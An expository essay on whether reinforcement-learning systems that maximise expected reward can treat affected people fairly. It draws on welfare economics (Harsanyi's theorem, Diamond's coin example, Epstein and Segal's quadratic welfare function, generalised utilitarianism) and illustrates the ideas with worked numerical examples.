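# Fair treatment of affected parties and the limits of expected reward

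## What an expected reward adds up

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number that grades the result, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns a higher total. Engineers use it to steer robots, time traffic lights and adjust chatbots' answers. Many of these systems also determine who gets what, such as whose parcel arrives first, which lane waits at a red light or which patient a health worker calls. Researchers therefore ask whether a system told to collect a high total on average can also treat the affected people fairly. Economists have argued over a version of this question since the 1950s, when John Harsanyi began developing a theory of social welfare for policies with uncertain results.

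### Rewards, returns and lotteries

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter in the field's standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, sets out the vocabulary. At each time step, the system observes the state of its surroundings and picks an action. One step later it receives a *reward*, which is always a single number. A robot that gathers empty cans might get +1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery dies and somebody has to rescue it. An *episode* is one complete run, such as a game of chess or a trip through a maze, and the *return* is the total of the rewards over that run. Some versions discount later rewards, which makes the return a weighted total where a can tomorrow counts for slightly less than a can today. A *policy* is the rule the system uses to pick its actions, and it may be random. For example, in a given state the robot might search with probability 0.7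 and wait with probability 0.3.

The same policy can, by chance, produce a different return each time. The usual goal is therefore to maximize the *expected* return, which is the average of the possible returns, each weighted by its probability. A robot that collects 10 cans on nine days out of ten and none on the tenth has an expected return of 9. Sutton and Barto claim, in what they call the reward hypothesis, that whatever people mean by a purpose can be thought of as maximizing the expected total of a single numerical signal.

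Economists call what a policy brings about a *lottery*, which is a list of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, write it as (p₁, x₁; … ; pₖ, xₖ). A policy that tosses a coin produces a lottery, and so does a policy with no randomness of its own if batteries fail by chance.

### A separate return for each person

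*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) begins with an imaginary logistics company that trains a system to complete as many deliveries as possible. Deliveries increase, but the system learns to favour dense clusters of easy addresses, and people elsewhere complain that their service has become much worse. When the engineers raise the reward for the neglected places, other places get worse service.

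Part of the trouble is that a single number doesn't show who received the parcels. Fan and colleagues therefore give every customer a separate reward at each step, and so a separate return at the end. An outcome then becomes a list, u = (u₁, u₂, … , uₙ), with one entry for each *stakeholder*, a person or group whose interests the system's decisions affect. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, use the same approach for a health programme that can contact only some of its members at a time, where one reward function might favour older people and another might favour people on low incomes.

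The mathematics comes from multi-objective reinforcement learning, a field that mostly deals with one user who has several aims, such as a quick, cheap journey. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) objects to treating these aims as if they were people who vote or bargain. But it accepts that a decision-maker who cares about other people can treat each person's utility as an objective, and can then explicitly impose fairness between them.

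With the list in hand, it becomes clear that an "expected sum" runs three operations together. Write rᵢₜ for the reward of person i at step t. A system with a single reward that counts everyone equally maximises

E[ Σᵢ Σₜ rᵢₜ ].

The inner sum adds over time, so a person's good day can offset the same person's bad day. The outer sum adds over people, so A's gain can offset B's loss. E averages over chance, so a gain in one possible outcome can offset a loss in another, although only one of the two will happen. As long as all three are plain sums and averages, their order doesn't change the result, so a designer may choose an order without noticing.

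### Welfare functions that favour equal shares

A *welfare function* W turns the list of utilities into one number. A person's utility here is her return, taken as a measure of how well she does. The simplest W is the sum, which doesn't depend on how utility is distributed. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a policy that gives one user 10 and the other 0 therefore scores higher than a policy that gives each of them 4.

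Most people who want a more even distribution of utility start from the Pigou–Dalton principle. Under this principle, welfare should rise when a better-off person gives some utility to a worse-off one, so that the total stays the same and the gap shrinks. Moulin shows in *Cardinal Welfarism* that if W has the form g(u₁) + … + g(uₙ), such transfers never lower W if and only if g is concave, which means that each further unit of utality adds no more than the one before. If each further unit adds strictly less, the transfers always raise W. "Concave" is also a looser label for welfare functions that favour more equal shares, and three of these matter most in what follows.

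The *geometric mean*, or Nash welfare, multiplies the n utilities and takes the n-th root. The unequal policy above scores √(10 × 0) = 0 and the equal one scores √(4 × 4) = 4. The *minimum*, or egalitarian welfare, is the utility of whoever is worst off, so the scores are again 0 and 4. The *generalised Gini* function ranks people from worst off to best off and takes a weighted sum of their utilities, with the largest weight on the worst off. Mongin and Pivato give the two-person version as (3x₁ + x₂)/4, where x₁ is the lower utility, so the two policies score 2.5 and 4.

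The sum, the geometric mean and the minimum belong to one family, the p-means:

Wₚ(u) = ( (1/n) Σᵢ uᵢᵖ )^(1/p).

At p = 1, the power mean is the ordinary average, which ranks outcomes the same way the sum does. It approaches the geometric mean as p falls towards 0, and the minimum as p goes to minus infinity. Lowering p gives more weight to the people who are worst off.

Moulin uses a shared radio to compare these three members of the family. Each listener likes exactly one of five stations and gets utility only while it plays. Suppose ten listeners are split 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1 among the stations. To maximise the sum, the manager plays the most popular station all day. To maximise the minimum, the manager gives each station a fifth of the time. To maximise the geometric mean, the manager gives each station time in proportion to its fans, which is 40, 30, 10, 10 and 10 per cent. Moulin finds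 this compromise appealing when the choice of station is a matter of taste. If the stations carried news from the listeners' home towns, he thinks equal time would make more sense. If they were sinking boats and a rescuer could reach only one, he would send the rescuer to the boat with the most people.

Ranking outcomes by their minimum can also be extreme. Weng (2019) points out in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* that it puts an outcome where everyone has 1 above an outcome where one person has 0 and everyone else has 100. The weights in the Gini function let a designer choose a less extreme ranking.

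All of this requires utilities that can be compared between people. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, assumes that utilities are measurable and comparable, and Moulin acknowledges that this assumption is more reasonable in some cases than in others. The distance from someone's home to the post office can be measured objectively, but a taste for cake or art has no common scale. The welfare functions also differ in what they require of utilities. Doubling all of B's utilities can change which option has the highest sum, but not which has the highest geometric mean. Adding a constant to all of B's utilities doesn't change the ranking by sums but can change the ranking by geometric means, which also requires that nobody's utility be negative.

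### Averaging before or after

If W is not a sum, the result can depend on whether W is applied before or after other operations, such as adding rewards over time. Suppose A has the use of a tool on Monday and B on Tuesday, and each gets a reward of 1 on the day they have it and 0 on the other. The geometric mean of the day's rewards is 0 on both days, while the geometric mean of the two-day returns is 1. Adding over time first therefore treats taking turns as equal treatment, but it requires the system to keep track of whose turn it was. For example, the shopping assistant that Fan and colleagues describe should track who got their favourite dessert last week.

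Suppose each person's rewards are already added up into a return. The returns still have to be combined across chance outcomes and across people, and there are three objectives to choose from.

The *expected sum*, E[Σu], adds up everyone's utility in each outcome and averages over chance.

The *welfare of expectations*, W(E[u]), is W applied to the list of each person's expected utility. It is called the *ex ante* objective because it depends on people's prospects before the outcome is known. Reinforcement learning researchers call it scalarised expected returns (SER).

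The *expected welfare*, E[W(u)], applies W to each outcome separately and then averages the results. It measures how benefits are distributed after the outcome is known, so it is the *ex post* objective. It is also called expected scalarised returns (ESR).

When W is a weighted sum, the difference between ex ante and ex post disappears. Let outcome k have probability pₖ and give person i the utility uᵢₖ. Then

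E[W(u)] = Σₖ pₖ Σᵢ wᵢ uᵢₖ = Σᵢ wᵢ Σₖ pₖ uᵢₖ = W(E[u]),

since one may add up a table of numbers by rows or by columns. With every weight equal to 1, both sides are the expected sum. This is the "linearity of expectation" by which *Fair Division of Lotteries* (2026) equates ex ante and ex post utilitarian welfare. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proved a result in the opposite direction: a rule for social choice that meets a linearity condition, and never passes up a change that would benefit everyone, has to be utilitarian.

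When W is concave, Jensen's inequality gives E[W(u)] ≤ W(E[u]). The two sides differ when individual outcomes are unequal but even out on average. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026) studies this gap for the placing of a public facility, where the concern is the person who travels farthest. If A and B are one unit apart and a coin toss decides which of them the facility is built next to, each expects to travel half a unit, so the highest expected distance is 0.5. But one of them will certainly travel the whole unit, so the expected highest distance is 1.

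Researchers in multi-objective learning usually decide whether to apply the utility function to average results or to each possible result based on how often the policy will run. Rodriguez-Soto (2026), in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, contrasts a commuter, who cares about average travel time over months of trips, with a patient who will choose a treatment once. The commuter's navigation system should apply the function to averages, and the patient's doctor should apply it to each possible result. This advice concerns one person's interests and only partly carries over to several people, because repeated decisions can even out the results between A and B only if the same A and B are affected each time.

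### One good and two people

A small example shows how the three objectives differ. An indivisible good is worth 1 to whichever of A or B gets it. The system can always give it to A, toss a fair coin for it, or make A and B take turns. Each handover wastes some of the good's use, so taking turns leaves each of them with 0.45. Let W be the geometric mean.

| Option | Outcomes (A, B) | Expected utilities | E[Σu] | W(E[u]) | E[W(u)] |
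|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | (1, 0) for certain | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin | (1, 0) or (0, 1), half each | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Share | (0.45, 0.45) for certain | (0.45, 0.45) | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

In the coin row, one person always gets the good, so the expected sum is 1. Each person's expected reward is 0.5, so the geometric mean of their expected rewards is also 0.5. But in either outcome one person gets nothing, which makes the geometric mean of the actual rewards 0, so its average over the two outcomes is 0 as well.

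The expected sum ranks always giving the good to A equal with tossing a coin for it, and ranks sharing last. The economist Peter Diamond used a tie of this kind to argue against Harsanyi in 1967. The welfare of expectations ranks the coin first, sharing second and "always A" last. Expected welfare ranks sharing first and the other two equal. Fan and colleagues use almost the same example to defend expected welfare, arguing that a policy that is unfair in every episode should not count as fair.

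The result does not depend on the geometric mean being zero whenever one person has nothing. With the Gini function (3x₁ + x₂)/4, the three options score 0.25, 0.5 and 0.45 on the welfare of expectations, and 0.25, 0.25 and 0.45 on expected welfare, so both rankings are unchanged. Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*, give a two-step problem with the same pattern in which nobody ends up with zero. An equal mixture of two lopsided actions is best on expected returns, whose product is 25, but the product in the actual outcomes is only 9. A middle action gives a product of 16 by either measure and is best on expected welfare. A weighted sum picks one of the lopsided actions.

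How much waste is worth accepting for an equal result depends on the choice of W and on whether the averaging comes before or after W is applied. If sharing wasted nothing and gave each person 0.5, all three options would have an expected sum of 1, and sharing would tie with the coin on the welfare of expectations. If each person gets less than 0.5, sharing loses to the coin on both the expected sum and the welfare of expectations. On expected welfare with the geometric mean, sharing beats the coin at any level above zero, so 0.01 each ranks above a coin toss for the whole good. With the Gini function, sharing beats the coin on expected welfare only if each person gets more than 0.25.

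Many people would probably rank sharing first, the coin second and "always A" last. If W rises with each person's utility and treats A and B alike, none of the three objectives gives that ranking. The welfare of expectations always ranks the coin above a wasteful share, and expected welfare always ties the coin with "always A". Which of these objectives, if any, does fairness require?

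## The argument that no expected value can prefer a fair coin flip

In 1955 Harsanyi published a theorem showing that a few assumptions about rational choice and unanimity imply ranking options by the expected weighted sum of people's utilities. He thought the assumptions almost trivial. In a two-page reply in 1967, Diamond pointed out that anyone who accepts them and cares equally about A and B has to be indifferent between tossing a coin to decide who gets a good and giving it to A.

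### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem relies on expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk. According to this theory, each outcome can be assigned a number, its utility, so that the better of two lotteries is always the one with the higher average utility. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) lists four axioms behind the theory. Completeness means that of any two lotteries, at least one is at least as good as the other. Transitivity means that if lottery p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r. Continuity rules out outcomes that are infinitely better or worse than others. Independence, which matters most here, means that if p is at least as good as q, then mixing each with the same third lottery in the same proportion keeps that order.

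Harsanyi assumed that each person's ranking of lotteries obeys these axioms, that society's ranking obeys them too, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everybody in it is. It follows, in the notation of Mongin and Pivato, that society's utility for any lottery p is

W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b,

where Uᵢ(p) is person i's expected utility. So far some of the weights aᵢ could be negative. They can all be positive if society also prefers p to q whenever somebody prefers p and nobody prefers q. This is a strong form of the ex ante Pareto principle.

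Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show where the plus signs come from with an example about fruit. Ann's treat is an apple, Bob's is a strawberry, and both of them like coconuts least. Let V be society's utility, and set V to 0 when both get coconuts. Now compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads brings both treats and tails brings two coconuts. In the second, heads brings Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, while tails brings Ann a coconut and Bob his strawberry. Ann has half a chance of an apple either way, and Bob has half a chance of a strawberry, so both are indifferent. Society must then be indifferent as well, and because its utilities are averages,

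½V(apple, strawberry) + ½ · 0 = ½V(apple, coconut) + ½V(coconut, strawberry).

Doubling both sides gives V(apple, strawberry) = V(apple, coconut) + V(coconut, strawberry), so society's utility is the sum of a part for Ann and a part for Bob. If Bob keeps his coconut, society must rank lotteries over Ann's fruit exactly as Ann does. Two expected-utility scales that rank all lotteries alike can differ only in their zero and their unit. Ann's part is therefore her own utility times a weight, and the same is true of Bob's.

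In the first toss Ann and Bob always get equal results, and in the second, one always does better than the other. Somebody who cares about equal results might well prefer the first toss, but the unanimity premise rules out that preference if Ann and Bob are both indifferent. Diamond's example shows that the independence axiom similarly rules out preferring an option because it gives people equal chances.

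The theorem doesn't make the weights equal. It also requires everyone to agree on the probabilities. Mongin and Pivato explain that if two people differ in both their utilities and their probability estimates, the premises usually contradict each other. The economist Amartya Sen questioned whether the U's measure well-being at all. Suppose a woman prefers a certain $500 to a coin toss for $1,000. Her utility then rises more from $0 to $500 than from $500 to $1,000. That may mean that the first $500 does her more good, or only that she dislikes gambling. Mongin and Pivato think Sen's point shows that these utilities might not measure well-being, not that they don't. If a learning system's return for a customer measures how well she does, and not which gambles she would accept, Harsanyi's theorem alone is no reason to add it to other people's returns.

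### Diamond's coin

Diamond accepted that individuals might obey expected utility theory, but not that society should. In his example, a government faces the earlier choice between "always A" and a fair coin, on behalf of two people with equal claims to the good.

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | A gets it | A gets it |
| Fair coin | A gets it | B gets it |

Diamond thought the coin better because it gives B a "fair shake". The economist Mark Machina later made the same point with a mother who has one present and two children, and who would rather draw lots than choose between them. Many people agree with her. But the following four statements cannot all be true:

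1. It is just as good if B gets the good as if A does.
2. Society's ranking of lotteries obeys the independence axiom.
3. To describe an outcome fully, it is enough to say who gets the good.
4. Tossing the coin is strictly better than giving the good to A.

"A gets it" and "B gets it" are equally good, so by independence, mixing each half and half with "A gets it" gives two equally good mixtures. The first mixture always gives the good to A, and the second is the fair coin. The coin is therefore no better than "always A", which contradicts the preference for the coin. The argument needs the statement about descriptions because without it, "B gets it after a fair toss" could be a different and better outcome than "B gets it".

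The same contradiction follows from State Dominance, a much weaker condition than independence. It holds that if one option's outcome is at least as good as another's however the world turns out, then the first option is at least as good overall. The government's two options have the same result after heads and different but equally good results after tails, so neither option can be better than the other. Mongin and Pivato report that decision theorists find State Dominance compelling and that many rivals to expected utility theory include it. Replacing expected utility with one of those rivals in society's ranking therefore still doesn't allow society to prefer the coin flip.

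Behind all this is a simple fact about averages. Let V(x) be any number that measures how good outcome x is, let a lottery give outcome xₖ the probability pₖ, and let M be the highest of the values V(xₖ). Then

Σₖ pₖV(xₖ) ≤ Σₖ pₖM = M,

because the probabilities add up to 1. An average cannot exceed its best component. If the coin were strictly better than giving the good to A and also strictly better than giving it to B, the average of two numbers would have to be larger than both.

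The argument also applies when V is the geometric mean, the minimum or the Gini function of the utilities instead of their sum. This is why expected welfare, E[W(u)], tied the coin with "always A" in the earlier example. A larger penalty for inequality lowers the value of "A gets it" and "B gets it" by the same amount, so the tie remains. The welfare of expectations, W(E[u]), can prefer the coin only because it isn't an average of the values of outcomes.

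A small difference in value also breaks the tie. If the good is worth 1 in A's hands and 0.99 in B's, the coin flip has an expected value of 0.995, so a system that maximises expected value will give the good to A every time. And when the good is worth exactly the same in either's hands, a fair coin has the same expected value as a loaded one that gives B only one chance in a hundred.

### Utility functions that already dislike inequality

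Fudenberg and Levine (2010), in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, show that the conflict in Diamond's example arises under much weaker conditions than an exact tie and an indivisible good. They consider a person who chooses how much money she and another person will get, and write (8, 5) when she gets 8 and the other person gets 5.

Suppose she likes (8, 5) at least as much as (7, 7). Now suppose a coin is flipped. Heads gives her 1,000 and the other person nothing, and she chooses between the same two options for tails. She may feel that she ought to accept (7, 7) on tails because heads already favors her. Fudenberg and Levine call this reversal "ex ante fairness for you". Their Theorem 1 states that nobody who obeys independence can ever show it. The proof takes one line, because under independence, adding the same heads outcome to both options can't reverse their order.

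Theorem 2 covers the reverse case, in which the chooser passes up a gain at the other person's expense when the results are certain, but takes it in a coin flip whose other outcome is bad enough for her. This also violates independence. Both theorems require independence only for fair coin flips, and neither assumes a particular view of which division of the money is fair.

The theorems matter because economists already have utility functions for people who dislike inequality. In the model of Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, a person with m who faces another with y has the utility

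U(m, y) = m − α max(y − m, 0) − β max(m − y, 0).

The α term is her dislike of having less than the other person, and the β term is her milder dislike of having more. If β = 0.2, then (8, 5) is worth 8 − 0.6 = 7.4, (7, 7) is worth 7, and the heads outcome, (1000, 0), is worth 800. Averaged over the coin flip, the selfish option is worth 403.7 and the equal one 403.5. The selfish option's lead shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2 because tails has only a one-half chance, but no heads outcome, however unequal, could reverse it.

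The model of Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin combines a person's own payoff, the lower of the two payoffs and their total. Taking its expected value has the same effect, and Fudenberg and Levine find the same for three other well-known models. Applying such functions to average incomes instead can restore the concern for fair chances, though with some loss of fairness in results. A designer who puts a penalty for inequality into a reward function and then maximises its expected value is in the same position as Fehr and Schmidt's chooser. The penalty changes which outcomes the system prefers, but it doesn't make the system consider what would have happened had the coin landed the other way.

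### The case for indifference

A defender of the expected sum can accept the whole argument and still deny that the coin is better. There is one good for two people, so one of them will go without it, with or without the coin. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) sides with Diamond but acknowledges this as a possible justification for indifference. Harsanyi defended indifference in 1975 by arguing that social decisions should meet the ordinary standards of rationality. Sen replied that this begs the question, since Diamond's example is a test of what those standards are.

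A better defence starts from what a chance is worth to the person who gets it. Henning, in *From Choice to Chance?*, imagines that you and a stranger are both in deadly danger and a rescuer can reach only one of you. The rescuer will either hold a fair lottery or save the person whose name he wrote down earlier. You don't know whose name it is and think yours as likely as the stranger's. Henning thinks you would not pay to have the lottery, because your prospect of survival is one half either way. Counting the chance as a further benefit would count the same thing twice. And someone who loses the lottery and dies is no better off for having had a good chance of living.

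This is a good argument against treating a chance as a consolation prize, but it is less effective against Diamond, whose preference doesn't have to rest on that idea. The welfare of expectations counts a half chance of the good once, as 0.5. The two people's prospects add up to 1 with or without a coin toss, which changes only how that total is divided between them. A defender of the sum still has to explain why that division doesn't matter.

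If indifference is right, one explanation for why so many people want the coin is that it keeps bad motives out of the decision. In 1841 a ship sank and its crew, among them a seaman called Holmes, put some passengers out of an overloaded longboat. Judge Baldwin, who tried Holmes, held that the crew should have drawn lots, partly because nothing else could "guard against partiality and oppression". An expected sum can include this benefit. Suppose that letting an official choose would lead to bribes and quarrels that lower the total for A and B by 0.1. Choosing directly then scores 0.9 and the coin scores 1, because the coin leads to better outcomes.

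On this view, there is no reason to flip a coin when there is no bias. Henning adds that other methods guard against bias just as well. The rescuer could draw a random date and save whoever has the next birthday. If A's birthday falls a week before B's, A wins on all but about seven days of the year, so the chances are far from equal, but the rescuer's prejudice can't affect the result. A lottery also doesn't stop a prejudiced official from deciding beforehand that the two claims aren't equal. Henning concludes that lotteries are permissible and often useful, but that nobody has shown them to be morally required. The argument from bias doesn't address Judge Baldwin's other reason for using lots, which was that they put people with equal rights "upon an equal footing".

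Harsanyi also argued that even if chance had moral value, nature has already supplied it. People's genes and circumstances come from what he called the "great biological lottery", and he asked why a bureaucrat's lottery should be any fairer. Even if the government always drafts the green-eyed man and never the blue-eyed one, each had the same chance of green eyes before birth. If a new lottery improved matters, a government with the technology ought to reshuffle everyone's genes at random, which hardly anybody wants.

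### What each premise costs to give up

Someone who stops claiming that the coin flip is better must also rank some other policies as equal. Epstein and Segal imagine that organ transplants have become free and safe. When a person's kidneys fail, society could leave that person ill, or pick a healthy person at random and force the two to swap kidneys. One person is ill either way, so the expected sum is the same under both policies. Reshuffling genes also leaves the sum unchanged, as Sen pointed out to Harsanyi. Most people would object to both the forced swap and the reshuffling, so the examples that Harsanyi used against lotteries also count against using a sum.

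Denying that it is as valuable for B to have the good as for A abandons impartiality and still doesn't support flipping the coin. If it is better for A to have the good, then giving it to A is better than flipping the coin. Sen once noted that the comparison requires more information than a sum does, because a sum uses only the sizes of people's gains and losses, while Diamond's case also compares how well off A and B are.

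One can also count the fairness of the toss as part of the outcome, along with who gets the good. Expected utility theory then allows a preference for the coin flip, but the value of an outcome depends on the procedure that led to it, and one has to specify which differences in procedure count. If any difference may count, no preference could violate the independence axiom.

Giving up Harsanyi's unanimity premise doesn't let an expected value prefer the coin flip, because the contradiction doesn't depend on that premise. Giving it up does allow a concern for equal outcomes, but it also means sometimes choosing an option that gives everyone a worse prospect. Expected welfare did this when it ranked 0.45 for each person above a coin flip that gave each person an expected 0.5.

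That leaves independence, the axiom that Diamond rejected for society. The usual objection is that a society that rejects independence would never stop tossing the coin. Suppose A wins the toss. The government can now give A the good or toss again, which looks like the same choice it faced before, so the reasons for the first toss are also reasons for a second and a third.

Epstein and Segal answer that the choice is not the same, since B has now had a chance and lost. They propose that society judge a plan halfway through by how good the whole lottery, viewed from the start, would have been with that plan in it. In their example, one unit of health is worth 10 to whoever gets it. There are also two units of money. A person's first unit is worth 2 to her, and a second adds 1. Society multiplies the two people's expected utilities. Its best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each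 person one unit of money, so that both expect 5 + 2 = 7 and the product is 49.

Now suppose A wins the health. If society ignores the other way the coin could have landed and multiplies what A and B would each get now, keeping to the plan gives 12 × 2 = 24, while giving both units of money to B gives 10 × 3 = 30, so society would break its promise to A. If it also counts the other outcome, where A would have had 2 and B 12, keeping to the plan gives each of them an average of 7, for a product of 49. Switching gives A an average of 6 and B an average of 7.5, for a product of 45, so society keeps its promise and has no reason to toss again.

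The drawback is that what society should do now depends on things that could have happened but didn't. Epstein and Segal find that natural when the question is whether somebody has had a fair chance. It also lets them answer Harsanyi's point about genes, because if nature's lottery has already given everyone a chance, another lottery would make things worse. But chances have to be counted from some starting point, and Epstein and Segal don't specify one. A rule of always drafting the green-eyed man may already be a fair lottery if the count starts before birth, but not if it starts when the draft notices go out.

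## Fairness in people's chances

Tossing a fair coin to decide whether A or B gets a good leaves the outcome as unequal as giving it to A outright, but makes their expected utilities more equal. A rule that ranks the coin toss higher must therefore depend on the list of expected utilities, (U₁(p), … , Uₙ(p)), where Uᵢ(p) is the utility person i gets on average under policy p. *Ex ante fairness* is a property of this list.

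Equality can't be the only thing that counts, because a policy that destroys the good also gives both people the same prospect. The list also leaves out whether people win together or at each other's expense. The two coin tosses for Ann's and Bob's fruit, for example, are equally fair ex ante.

### Four axioms and a quadratic formula

In 1992, Epstein and Segal worked out what happens to Harsanyi's theorem if society is allowed to prefer the coin toss. Individuals still obey expected utility theory. Society still has a complete ranking of lotteries, but four conditions replace the requirement that it obey independence.

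The first two are close to Harsanyi's. *Strong Pareto* is the strong form of the ex ante Pareto principle, which made the weights in Harsanyi's sum positive. *Continuity* means society's ranking never jumps because of a tiny change in probabilities.

Under *mixture symmetry*, a society that finds two lotteries, p and q, equally good must also be indifferent between a mixture with probability α of p and 1 − α of q and the mixture with those probabilities swapped. In Diamond's example, giving A two chances in three is as good as giving B two chances in three. Epstein and Segal argue that by ranking p and q equal, society has judged that the claims of those who would gain from p balance the claims of those who would gain from q. If it then preferred the mixture that gave p the higher probability, it would contradict that judgment by favouring the first group.

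They don't think the same condition is reasonable for physical mixtures. Someone who likes a bottle of red wine as much as a steak may still care whether dinner is mostly wine or mostly steak, whereas a lottery would give her only one of the two. They also refuse to extend the condition to three equally good lotteries, where any two could swap probabilities while the third kept its own. If two of the three were the same lottery, the extended condition would make every mixture equally good, and tossing a coin would have no value.

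*Randomisation preference* is the condition that conflicts with Harsanyi. If society finds p and q equally good, but one person strictly prefers p and another strictly prefers q, then a fair coin toss between p and q is strictly better than either. The condition doesn't apply when nobody minds which of the two happens, because there is no conflict for a lottery to settle.

Epstein and Segal prove that society meets all four conditions if and only if it ranks policies by a function of the form

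W(u) = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼuᵢuⱼ + Σᵢ bᵢuᵢ,

where u is the list of expected utilities and W is strictly increasing and strictly quasi-concave. Strictly quasi-concave means that if two different lists are equally good, the list halfway between them is better than both. That is why society prefers to toss a coin. Mixture symmetry explains the squares and products. For any quadratic W and any two lists u and v,

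W(αu + (1 − α)v) − W((1 − α)u + αv) = (2α − 1)(W(u) − W(v)).

If u and v are equally good, the right-hand side is zero, so swapping the probabilities makes no difference. The harder part of the proof shows that, apart from relabelling the scale, no other kind of function works.

Mixture symmetry excludes some familiar welfare functions. With two people, the geometric mean ranks lists in the same order as the product u₁u₂, which is quadratic. With three people, the product is cubic and mixture symmetry fails. For example, the lists (4, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2) both have a product of 4. A 1/3 chance of the first and a 2/3 chance of the second gives expected utilities of (2, 5/3, 5/3), with a product of about 5.56. Swapping the probabilities gives (3, 4/3, 4/3), with a product of about 5.33. A designer who isn't convinced by mixture symmetry can still use the geometric mean, since Epstein and Segal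 accept that any strictly quasi-concave function of expected utilities expresses a concern for fair chances.

### What the formula does to A and B

If everyone counts alike and utilities are positive, Epstein and Segal suggest a special case with a single parameter:

W(u) = λ Σᵢ uᵢ² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ uᵢuⱼ, with λ at least 0 and below 1.

At λ = 1 the right-hand side would be the square of the total, (u₁ + … + uₙ)², which ranks policies as the expected sum does. Lower values of λ put more weight on equality. The function also equals a positive constant times (μ² − K·var), where μ is the average of people's expected utilities, var is their variance across people, and K = (1 − λ)/(n + λ − 1). This variance measures how much people's prospects differ from each other, not how risky those prospects are.

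With two people, the loaded coin gives A the good 99 times in 100, and sharing gives each person 0.45.

| Option | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Loaded coin | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Fair coin | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Share | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

At λ = 0.5, "always A" scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the fair coin scores 0.5 × (0.25 + 0.25) + 2 × 0.25 = 0.75. At λ = 1 they tie, as Harsanyi's axioms require. The loaded coin scores barely higher than "always A". Sharing always scores lower than the fair coin, and above λ ≈ 0.68 it also scores lower than "always A".

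The quadratic rule still favors a lottery when the benefits differ slightly. Suppose the good is worth 1 to A and b to B, with b less than 1. Maximizing the expected sum gives B no chance, but under the quadratic rule the best policy gives B some chance whenever b is greater than λ. At λ = 0.5, for example, B gets a chance if the good would benefit B more than half as much as it would benefit A. B's chance under the best policy usually isn't one half, because the rule also takes the total benefit into account.

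The formula needs utilities with a meaningful zero and a common unit. Doubling everybody's utility doesn't change how the options rank, but adding the same amount to everybody's utility can. If A and B each start with one more unit, "always A" leads to (2, 1) and sharing to (1.45, 1.45). At λ = 0.5, "always A" now scores 6.5 and sharing about 6.3, which reverses their order. The fair coin is still best, at 6.75. A designer who takes returns straight from a simulator, where the zero may be arbitrary, could therefore unintentionally change how much waste the rule tolerates.

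### An observer who could be anyone

Harsanyi had another argument for adding up utilities, in which an *impartial observer* ranks policies without knowing which member of society she will be. She faces an imaginary lottery that decides whose life she gets and the real lottery that the policy produces. Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2009), in *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*, call the first "accidents of birth" and the second "life chances".

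Suppose Harsanyi's observer has an equal chance of being A or B. If A always gets the good, she gets it half the time, because half the time she is A. If a coin flip decides who gets the good, she also gets it half the time. She cares only about her total chance of having the good, so she is indifferent between the two cases. Grant and colleagues let the observer distinguish between them.

They do this without giving up independence. Each person obeys it for the real lotteries that she faces, and the observer obeys it for the imaginary lotteries that she faces. When the observer is certain to be a particular person, she adopts that person's preferences. If no two policies are ranked the same way by everybody, these assumptions lead to

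V = Σᵢ zᵢ φᵢ(Uᵢ),

where zᵢ is her chance of being person i and φᵢ is an increasing function. Grant and colleagues call this *generalised utilitarianism*. Harsanyi's sum is the case where every φᵢ is a straight line. Their second result is that the φᵢ are concave exactly when the observer weakly prefers life chances to accidents of birth. If φ is the square root, "always A" scores ½√1 + ½√0 = 0.5, and the coin scores √0.5, or about 0.71.

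This rule treats bystanders differently from Epstein and Segal's quadratic formula. Suppose there is a third person, C, who has a utility of 1 whatever happens. In generalised utilitarianism, C contributes the same amount to every option and so has no effect on how A and B should be treated. The quadratic formula multiplies C's utility by A's and B's. At λ = 0.5, "always A" now scores 3 and sharing 2.91, although sharing scored higher with only two people. It is hard to see why C's presence should make it better for A to keep everything. The fair coin is best with or without C, so this doesn't affect Diamond's case, but it counts against using the quadratic formula to decide how much waste to accept.

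### When people dislike the risk

A lottery also exposes people to risk, which many dislike. Epstein and Segal give the example of a military draft. Unless the draw happens at birth, people have to plan their lives before they know whether they will have to serve. Grant and colleagues imagine a society where everyone is extremely averse to risk but the observer hardly minds it. She might prefer people to "know their fates" from birth, which would make her the opposite of an ex ante egalitarian.

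Money makes the trade-off easier to see, because expected utility already includes people's dislike of risk. Suppose a planner can give $100 to either A or B, who feel the same way about risk. Let c be the guaranteed amount that each would find as good as a 50% chance of the $100. If they dislike risk, c is below $50. Let e be the amount that, given to each of them, would be as good for society as giving $100 to A alone. If society dislikes inequality, e is also below $50.

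Both people are indifferent between the toss and c for certain, so by the ex ante Pareto principle, society is too. Giving A everything is as good as e each. More money for everyone is better, so the toss is better than giving A everything if and only if c is greater than e. In other words, *society has to be more averse to inequality than individuals are to risk.*

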